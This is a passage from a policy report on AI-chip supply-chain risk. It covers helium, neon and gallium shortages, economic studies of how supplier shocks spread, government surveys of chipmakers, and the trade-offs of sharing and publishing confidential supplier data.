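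If Kara was right about the reserves, factories kept running for more than five months after their reserves should have run out, so new supply must have mattered more than factory stocks. Petroni and Orru point to long-term contracts and to underground caverns that hold more helium than chipmakers use in a year. They also quote an analyst at Moody's who thinks the main reason is that chip companies can outbid almost everyone else. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so after a 30% loss of supply they needed only 36% of what remained.

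The 88% figure for Taiwan was a poor guide to how hard Qatar would be to replace, because it described a choice of supplier. Buyers had moved towards Qatar within four years and moved away again within months. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes a US energy official as saying that helium "could be a single point of failure". The gas is very hard to replace, but buyers were able to get it from suppliers outside Qatar.

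That might not hold if more producers withdrew. St. John reports that Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users, and *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) describes China doing the same in July. One country's failure can therefore reduce supply from undamaged producers elsewhere, and a calculation that removes one supplier at a time would not count that loss.

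The war also threatened other materials. South Korea's government began monitoring 14 chipmaking supplies that depend on the Middle East. Tom's Hardware singled out bromine; South Korea imports 90% of its supply from Israel. South Korean HBM exports were still growing in September, so no shortage among the 14 seems to have stopped the memory makers.

### Correct warnings, false alarms and surprises

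A supplier can fail as predicted without the expected consequences. GAO correctly expected neon supply to fall, but chip production continued. The table sorts the cases by whether production fell, because that is what planners want to predict.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct warning | Gallium and germanium in part: supply fell and prices rose sharply, but with no known loss of AI chips |
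| False alarm | Resin in 1993 (warnings after the explosion), Japan's 2019 restrictions, neon, quartz, helium so far |
| Surprise | Renesas's car microcontrollers |
| No prominent warning and little loss | Wafers and substrate resin in 2011 |

Ranking nodes by concentration did not fully succeed in any of the cases. People who used this method had listed the metals and gases, whose disruption had little or no visible effect on chip output, but had missed the car chips, where the effect was large.

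Some false alarms may have been useful warnings. Laser makers cut neon use because of the 2014 scare, and the neon shortage of 2022 encouraged South Korean companies to diversify their gas supplies before the Iran war. The table can't show whether a danger was never serious or buyers averted it.

False alarms about inexpensive inputs also cost little. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 billion a year on production and could buy six months' supply of a chemical for $5 million. A one-month stop would waste about $830 million of production spending, so the reserve would be worth buying if it had more than a 0.6% chance of preventing such a stop, even if the chemical eventually spoiled. A planner can therefore tolerate dozens of false alarms about chemicals, but not about projects that cost billions, such as a spare packaging plant.

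### What studies of thousands of firms found

Individual cases are few and mostly famous, so economists have looked for the same effect in ordinary company accounts. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied major natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. They mapped supplier links using American companies' disclosures of customers above the 10% threshold, then compared sales growth between companies with suppliers in a disaster area and companies without.

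The average customer of an affected supplier lost 2 to 3 percentage points of sales growth, roughly a quarter of the sample's average growth of about 10% a year. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. If customers had lost sales in proportion to that spending, a drop of about 4.5 points in a supplier's growth would have lowered their growth by only about 0.11 points. The actual effect was roughly 18 to 27 times as large. In total, for each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

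The losses depended on whether the input was specific, meaning hard to buy elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this by whether the supplier's industry sold differentiated or standard goods, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it had. Customers' sales fell significantly only when the disaster hit a supplier of specific inputs. Disasters did not hurt these suppliers more than others, so greater damage to the suppliers does not explain the difference in their customers' losses.

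This finding fits the contrast between Renesas's microcontrollers and silicon wafers, and is better evidence for it than either case alone. But it has limits for ranking chip suppliers, because the study located each supplier by its headquarters, covered many industries, and measured average losses, while a planner worries about the worst ones.

Customers' sales growth fell most about three to five quarters after the disaster, later than their suppliers' did. A planner who declares a false alarm after two months may therefore be too early. In November, the helium shortage was eight months old and had only just reached that period.

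Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the 2011 Japanese earthquake with a much fuller map, which covered about half of all Japanese companies. They compared companies close to the disaster area in the supply network with companies further away in it, wherever they were on the ground. The year after the earthquake, sales growth was lower by:

- 3.8 percentage points for companies with a supplier in the disaster area
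- 2.8 points for the customers of those companies
- 3.1 points for companies with a customer in the disaster area

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but the researchers estimate that the disaster reduced national economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links to the rest of the country. Damage at tier 2 was about three quarters as large as at tier 1, which supports looking beyond direct suppliers.

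Carvalho and colleagues show how far losses spread, but they don't compare specific inputs with standard ones. They even found that companies could, on average, substitute between suppliers to a small extent over the year. The claim that input specificity drives losses therefore rests mainly on Barrot and Sauvagnat.

### Whether the same rescues would work for AI chips

Sceptics can fairly point out that people predicted a serious chip shortage after nearly every one of these events, but stocks, recycling or new suppliers prevented it. The usual reply is that the events were short or partial, or affected replaceable inputs.

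The first part of that reply fits the quartz stoppage, which was short, but not the disruptions to neon, helium and gallium. Neon production in Mariupol did not resume, helium had been scarce for eight months by November 2026, and China has restricted gallium for more than three years. Chipmakers coped with these disruptions because they could get the same material elsewhere and could usually outbid other users. The table compares helium with the three nodes that rank highest for accelerators.

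| What might help | Helium | HBM | Advanced packaging | Insulating film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Caverns hold over a year of chipmakers' use | 1–3 months, assumed | 1–3 months, assumed | 2–6 months, assumed |
| Spare output elsewhere | Yes, mainly American | Almost none in 2026 | Little | Little |
| Time to qualify a replacement | Short, if pure enough | 6–18 months | Months, or longer after a redesign | 1–2 years |
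| Other users to outbid | About three quarters of demand | Under 10% | Under 10% | Makers of other processors |

The last row may be the most important. In a shortage of HBM or packaging, the four largest accelerator designers could outbid one another, but they already used over 90% of the supply in 2025, so total accelerator output would fall almost in line with supply.

The sceptical view is therefore convincing for gases, metals and bulk chemicals, and a planner should move these down a ranking that relies on country shares. It is much less convincing for packaging and HBM, which resemble the Renesas chips more than helium because each product needs its own design work and testing. Film falls in between because it is a standard material, but buyers still need a year or more to replace it.

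Processor fabrication is the hardest to judge by this comparison. Accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for wafers if TSMC lost one factory, as chipmakers outbid other helium users, but not if it lost most of its factories.

### What no past case can test

No leading-edge foundry has ever shut down for months. Taiwan's recent earthquakes did TSMC too little damage to show how it would recover from a long shutdown. No event has taken ASML or Zeiss out of the supply chain either, and the 2025 halt in design software sales to China ended before many licences could expire.

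Seven events without a worldwide stop are also weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If every comparable event had a 35% chance of stopping chip production everywhere, seven in a row would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time. The record can't rule out a risk that high even for comparable events, and the loss of a foundry isn't comparable to them.

Several of the disruptions also came when they were easier to absorb. Memory makers had too much stock in 2019, and chip demand weakened in late 2022 and 2023, just as neon and then gallium became scarce. Of the recent disruptions, only the loss of helium came in a year when the whole AI supply chain was at full capacity, and chipmakers could buy helium from other suppliers.

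Renesas recovered partly because customers sent people to repair its factory and because it moved some work to other sites. A blockade of Taiwan could also rule out both, since repair crews might be unable to reach the plants there and many of the sites that could take over the work are on the same island.

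## Obtaining confidential supplier data and deciding what to publish

A planner can't learn from past disruptions how soon TSMC could restore lost packaging capacity or how much insulating film the makers of substrates have in stock today. Companies know some of this, and several governments have tried to get it from them.

### The voluntary US request of 2021

In September 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to companies throughout the supply chain. The department asked chipmakers about their inventories, lead times and order backlogs, and about the three largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, although the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hinted that she could use legal powers if companies didn't cooperate.

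The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reports more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. TSMC said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly left out similar details, after South Korea's government expressed concern about the request. The department acknowledged that some companies hadn't answered and others had answered less fully than their competitors, but it didn't name them.

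The best-known finding, published in January 2022, was that buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Few published figures come this close to measuring time to survive. The department pointed out that a two- or three-week stoppage abroad could close an American factory with only three to five days' stock.

The figure comes from only 25 chip users, according to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* adds that it covers 160 components that companies had named as the hardest to buy. Stocks of those components were almost bound to be low in 2021, so the figure is weak evidence about chips in general. A median also hides differences between buyers. Five companies with 1, 2, 4, 60 and 90 days' stock have the same median as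 five companies with 4 days each.

The worst shortages were in older chips for products such as cars and medical devices, so the results are little help in ranking suppliers of AI accelerators. But they show that a voluntary request can produce stock figures within about four months, at least when buyers are desperate for help, though customer lists were much harder to get.

### What legal compulsion added

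The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the government demand information from companies to study the country's industrial base. Deliberately refusing can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power for a 2023 study of about 200 organisations that together accounted for more than 60% of the world's chip sales. The BIS *Frequently Asked Questions* states that companies supporting the design, production or distribution of microelectronics in the United States had to take part.

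In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a second survey, about where American companies get older chips. It heard from 97 companies that put chips in their products. They had almost $3 trillion in combined annual revenue and used more than a sixth of the world's chips by value. BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that 44% of them couldn't say whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Another 38% said some did, and 17% said none did.

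A chip often has no visible mark that identifies the factory that made it, and the company that sells it may have used any of several foundries. One respondent said it bought many parts through distributors and that suppliers refused to share component data they considered proprietary. Defence suppliers had the same trouble and could identify the foundry for only 23% of their products that contained or probably contained Chinese-made chips.

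BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 2.8% of the chips in respondents' products. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so about 48 of them would come from Chinese-owned foundries if the same share applied to cars. The 2.8% estimate depends heavily on a few answers, because three large companies accounted for 80% of the chips from those foundries.

The most useful result for finding single points of failure came from a smaller group of 22 chip suppliers. They said no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them, and that they already used other foundries as well for another 41%. If BIS asked buyers of substrate film or advanced packaging the same question, the answers would improve a ranking more than another estimate of Ajinomoto's or TSMC's share.

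Even so, a company can't report what it doesn't know, and American law has limited reach over companies abroad. Ajinomoto's American subsidiary, for example, may not know how long its parent's Japanese film factory would take to recover from a fire.

A purchasing rule may uncover more about suppliers than a survey would. From December 2027, US agencies will not be allowed to buy products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Contractors will have to trace their chips or risk losing the agencies' business, much as companies learned to trace metals to smelters when the law required it.

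Congress has also considered making supply-chain mapping a permanent duty of the Commerce Department. Crowell & Moring reported in September 2024 that the Promoting Resilient Supply Chains Act had passed the House and was before the Senate. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and its supporters introduced new versions the same year. The original bill relied on information that companies volunteered, which it would have exempted from freedom-of-information requests. It would therefore have given companies more protection for the data they shared but put little new pressure on them to share it.

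The Commerce Department gathered further evidence in a national-security investigation of chip imports that it opened in April 2025. The investigation led to a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips in January 2026. Companies that comment in such an investigation have a reason to call their imports irreplaceable, because they might win an exemption. If they expected export controls, they might play down how hard their own products are to replace. Planners using either kind of evidence should consider what the respondent stood to gain.

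### The EU's proposed supply-chain platform

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, requires the European Commission to map the chip industry and watch for early signs of trouble, such as unusual increases in delivery times. But the Commission can compel companies to answer questions only after member states have activated a formal crisis stage, when a shortage is already doing serious damage.

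The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Chips Act 2.0, would replace that law. The proposal cites an evaluation that found that the EU knew too little about chip supply chains to prepare well for crises. Routine mapping would still rely mainly on public and commercial data, supplemented by voluntary requests, so it would have many of the same gaps as those sources. The larger change is that the Commission could demand information when it saw a risk of serious disruption, before any crisis stage.

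A company that deliberately or very carelessly gave a false, incomplete or late answer could face a fine of up to €300,000. ASML took in that much about every three and a half minutes in its record €11.7 billion quarter. The fine would hardly sway a large company that feared losing a trade secret. A legal demand could still help, because a supplier bound by a confidentiality agreement can show its customer that it had to answer.

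The proposal also tries to reward companies. It would set up an industry-led platform that models the supply chain, runs stress tests and warns members about risks. Members would see only their own data and anonymised reports. The Commission would not send direct demands to active members before a crisis. Unless officials defined "active" strictly, a company could join, contribute very little and still avoid those demands.

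Membership would be open to "domestic" companies, which under the proposal include companies from countries whose trade agreements give the EU access to public contracts. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so Ajinomoto and TSMC could probably join. Most companies wouldn't have to join, but certain officially recognised chip projects in the EU would.

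During a crisis, the Commission could ask about production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. That list doesn't include stocks or qualification times, which a planner would need to estimate how long a shortage might last. Its power to ask questions before a crisis is less narrowly defined, so it may be more useful.

These provisions could still change. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) notes that the proposal went to the Parliament's industry committee in June. The European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, called on 2 December for less administrative work for companies, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*. If lawmakers agree, they may well cut the reporting duties.

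### Japan, South Korea and the OECD

Japan's ministries are best placed to ask about resist, substrate film and low-expansion glass, because the main producers are Japanese. A 2022 economic security law lets them survey companies about the production, purchasing and storage of designated goods, including chips. Companies must make an effort to answer, but there is no penalty if they don't, so these surveys fall between the American voluntary request and the compulsory survey.

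More data won't prevent shortages if officials don't act on it, as South Korea found in 2021. China restricted exports of urea, which is used in an additive that most modern diesel trucks need, and Korean drivers began to run out of the additive. Trade statistics had already shown that nearly all of the country's industrial urea came from China, but officials hadn't acted on them. After the shortage, the government set up an early-warning system for about 4,000 imported products, and a 2024 law created a permanent structure for monitoring important supply chains.

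No single government can question every company in the AI chip supply chain, so some governments have begun to share information about the industry through the OECD's Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network. The OECD built its factory database partly to support this network, and it wants governments to agree on common product categories and coordinate national data collection. If Japan counted all resin films together and South Korea counted only films for processor substrates, for example, nobody could combine their figures.

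Confidentiality rules limit what governments can exchange. The EU proposal would let the Commission share information from companies with other governments only as aggregates that reveal nothing about any particular company. Because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, the total for those machines is ASML's own figure. Read strictly, the rule would therefore block governments from exchanging data on the suppliers that matter most.

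### Why companies keep supplier data secret

GAO listed opaque supplier networks among the long-term risks that the chip shortage exposed. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep them opaque. A list of the chemicals a resist maker buys, with quantities and purity grades, could help a rival work out the recipe. A supplier that learned it was a customer's only approved source could raise its prices. A customer could demand a discount if it learned that the supplier had six months of unsold stock.

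Competition law also gives suppliers a reason to withhold data. Memory makers that knew one another's stocks and production plans could more easily keep prices high. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States, while Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. The same three companies now make nearly all the world's HBM, so their lawyers have good reason to worry about a shared database.

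Companies may also distrust the government that is asking. BIS runs both the compulsory surveys and US export controls. A toolmaker that tells BIS that nobody else can make its product also tells export-control officials where they have leverage, and could lose its sales in China as a result. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, so Intel's competitors TSMC and Samsung now have to consider whether their answers could reach one of its shareholders. The EU proposal would also require a European chip company that answered a foreign government's questions during a crisis to give the Commission the same information.

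Sometimes a company keeps quiet because it doesn't know the answer. Admitting this to a customer or an investor would be awkward, and finding out could take months of work.

Promises of confidentiality address companies' worries about rivals and customers fairly well. They do little for a company that fears what the government itself will do, and nothing for one that doesn't know its own suppliers. A planner who wants better data should therefore find out why a company hasn't provided it before choosing a way to get it.

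### What each method of sharing would reveal

| Method | What the government would learn | What competitors would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Suppliers, stocks and recovery plans, if the company knows them | Nothing, unless the data leaked | Limited reach abroad |
| Trusted intermediary | Totals and averages | The same, if published | Totals can expose a dominant supplier |
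| Reporting above a threshold | Dependencies that companies recognise as serious | Nothing, unless the data leaked | Misses unrecognised dependencies |
| Encrypted joint computation | An agreed result | The same result | Can't detect false answers |
| Stress test | When output would fall, and by how much | Combined results, if published | Companies may count on the same backup |

An accounting firm already acts as a trusted intermediary for design-software vendors, collecting their confidential data so that their trade group can publish only totals. This works badly in concentrated markets, where a supplier can subtract its own figure from the total to estimate the leader's. Suppose three packaging companies have capacities of 90, 6 and 4, and the intermediary publishes the total of 100. The second company subtracts its own 6 and gets 94, within 5% of the leader's true figure. If three memory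 makers had capacities of 57, 22 and 21, the same subtraction would give 78, which is 37% too high. Statistical agencies use tests like this to decide which totals to withhold. They would probably allow the memory total and withhold the packaging total, although packaging is the more dangerous dependency.

**Thresholds.** A company could report only its most serious dependencies, which would save work and keep most of its supplier list private. A threshold based on spending would miss cheap inputs such as film, so a better one would cover any input whose loss would stop production for more than, say, three months. Companies should also have to report inputs when they don't know how long a loss would stop production. Otherwise the 44% that couldn't trace their chips would appear to have nothing to report.

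**Encrypted joint computation.** Companies can calculate a total without showing anyone their own numbers. Suppose three substrate makers hold 20, 50 and 80 tonnes of film. Each splits its number into three parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| Company | Stock | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 33 | −18 |
| B | 50 | 41 | −12 | 21 |
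| C | 80 | −9 | 60 | 29 |
| Sum | 150 | 37 | 81 | 32 |

Each company announces only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 150 tonnes, the correct total. Real systems choose the parts at random from a huge range, so a single part reveals nothing about the company's figure. Danish farmers used this kind of calculation in 2008 to set the price in an auction of sugar-beet contracts, and Boston employers have used it to compare men's and women's pay.

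The total can still reveal too much. Company A can subtract its own 20 tonnes and learn that B and C hold 130 between them. If B told A its figure, A could also work out C's. The calculation also doesn't check whether the figures the companies enter are true.

A related technique, which may be more valuable for chips, lets two companies compare encrypted supplier lists and learn only which names appear on both. For example, two substrate makers could discover that they depend on the same glassmaker without revealing any other supplier. But the comparison works only if both companies know the supplier and record it under the same name, so lower-tier suppliers would have to take part too.

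Bank regulators run stress tests, in which they describe an imaginary recession and calculate whether each bank could survive it. A chip regulator could similarly describe a six-month halt in film production and ask each substrate maker when its output would fall, by how much and for how long. The answers would directly give each maker's time to survive, and no company would have to hand over a supplier list.

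The answers could be too optimistic, especially if each company makes its plan alone. Suppose three substrate makers each expect to buy 30 tonnes a month from a rival film maker that has only 30 tonnes to spare. Each passes the test alone, but together they are 60 tonnes a month short. The organiser would have to ask which backup each company was counting on, add up the claims and run the test again. Bank regulators can check a bank's answers against detailed records, but a chip regulator without that power would have to trust the companies.

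For the film, a stress test followed by a few compulsory questions looks like the best combination. The test would show which companies run short first. Officials could then ask those companies, as well as Ajinomoto and its main competitors, for evidence about stocks, spare capacity and qualification. This would involve perhaps a dozen companies, far fewer than a complete map of the supply chain would require. The answers would help narrow the estimate of the film's recovery time, the missing figure that most affects the ranking.

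### Whether to publish the results

Supporters of open lists point out that secret ones are hard to correct. Outsiders can't check why SCALE, the Commerce Department's screening tool, rates chipmaking equipment as a lower risk than bare wafers. If the department published the data behind the rating, chipmakers could explain how much they rely on a single maker of EUV machines. Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers still repeat Taiwan's 92% share from 2019, but others can trace that figure to its source and challenge it.

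Public lists also help buyers prepare, though large companies can sometimes prepare privately. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota built a confidential database of its suppliers' sites and had suppliers hold two to six months' stock of chips. It kept its factories running in early 2021 while many competitors stopped, though it had to cut production later that year. A small cloud company has neither Toyota's staff nor its influence over suppliers, so it would gain more from a public list.

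Critics worry that such a list would show a hostile government or a criminal where to apply pressure. In 2010 WikiLeaks published a secret US list of foreign sites that American officials considered vital, and several governments condemned the leak as helpful to terrorists. No attack seems to have been publicly linked to the list since, but that is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because nobody can know who has studied the list.

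The danger of publishing the list depends on what it adds to public knowledge. The United States put gallium on a public list of critical minerals in 2018, five years before China restricted exports. China produced almost all the world's new gallium, so it hardly needed the American list to recognize the metal's importance. Likewise, an adversary learns nothing from being told that TSMC dominates packaging or that ASML makes every EUV machine. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an obscure chemical company several tiers down the supply chain, whose importance even its indirect customers may not have noticed.

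Publication can also cause the shortage it warns about. Fear alone raised memory prices after the 1993 resin explosion, although the explosion barely affected chip production. If a government announced that substrate makers had only two months' supply of film, buyers would rush to order more, and the richest would probably get it. Publishing stock figures several months late, or as broad ranges, would reduce this risk but make the figures less useful in an emergency.

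Governments have mostly chosen to publish summaries. BIS released percentages from its compulsory survey without identifying the respondents, but it named the Chinese foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, which made 78% of the chips that the surveyed suppliers bought from Chinese-owned foundries. The Commerce Department releases some of SCALE's sector findings and, according to Crowell & Moring, shares information with an industry advisory committee. It also planned exercises in 2025 with chemical and emerging-technology companies to practise responding to disruptions. The EU's platform would give members resilience indicators and anonymised reports.

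Sector scores protect individual companies, but they can hide an irreplaceable machine in an otherwise safe category. A government could instead publish a count, reporting, for example, that accelerator production depends on seven inputs that each have only one qualified supplier and would take more than a year to replace. This would tell the public how serious the problem is without revealing which companies to target.

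Officials could then privately warn the companies that depend on each of those inputs, since they are the ones that can build up stocks or qualify a second supplier. Each supplier on the restricted list should be able to check its own entry and correct mistakes. It would also be sensible to let a few cleared outside experts examine the whole list, because suppliers that see only their own entries can't notice that another company is missing.
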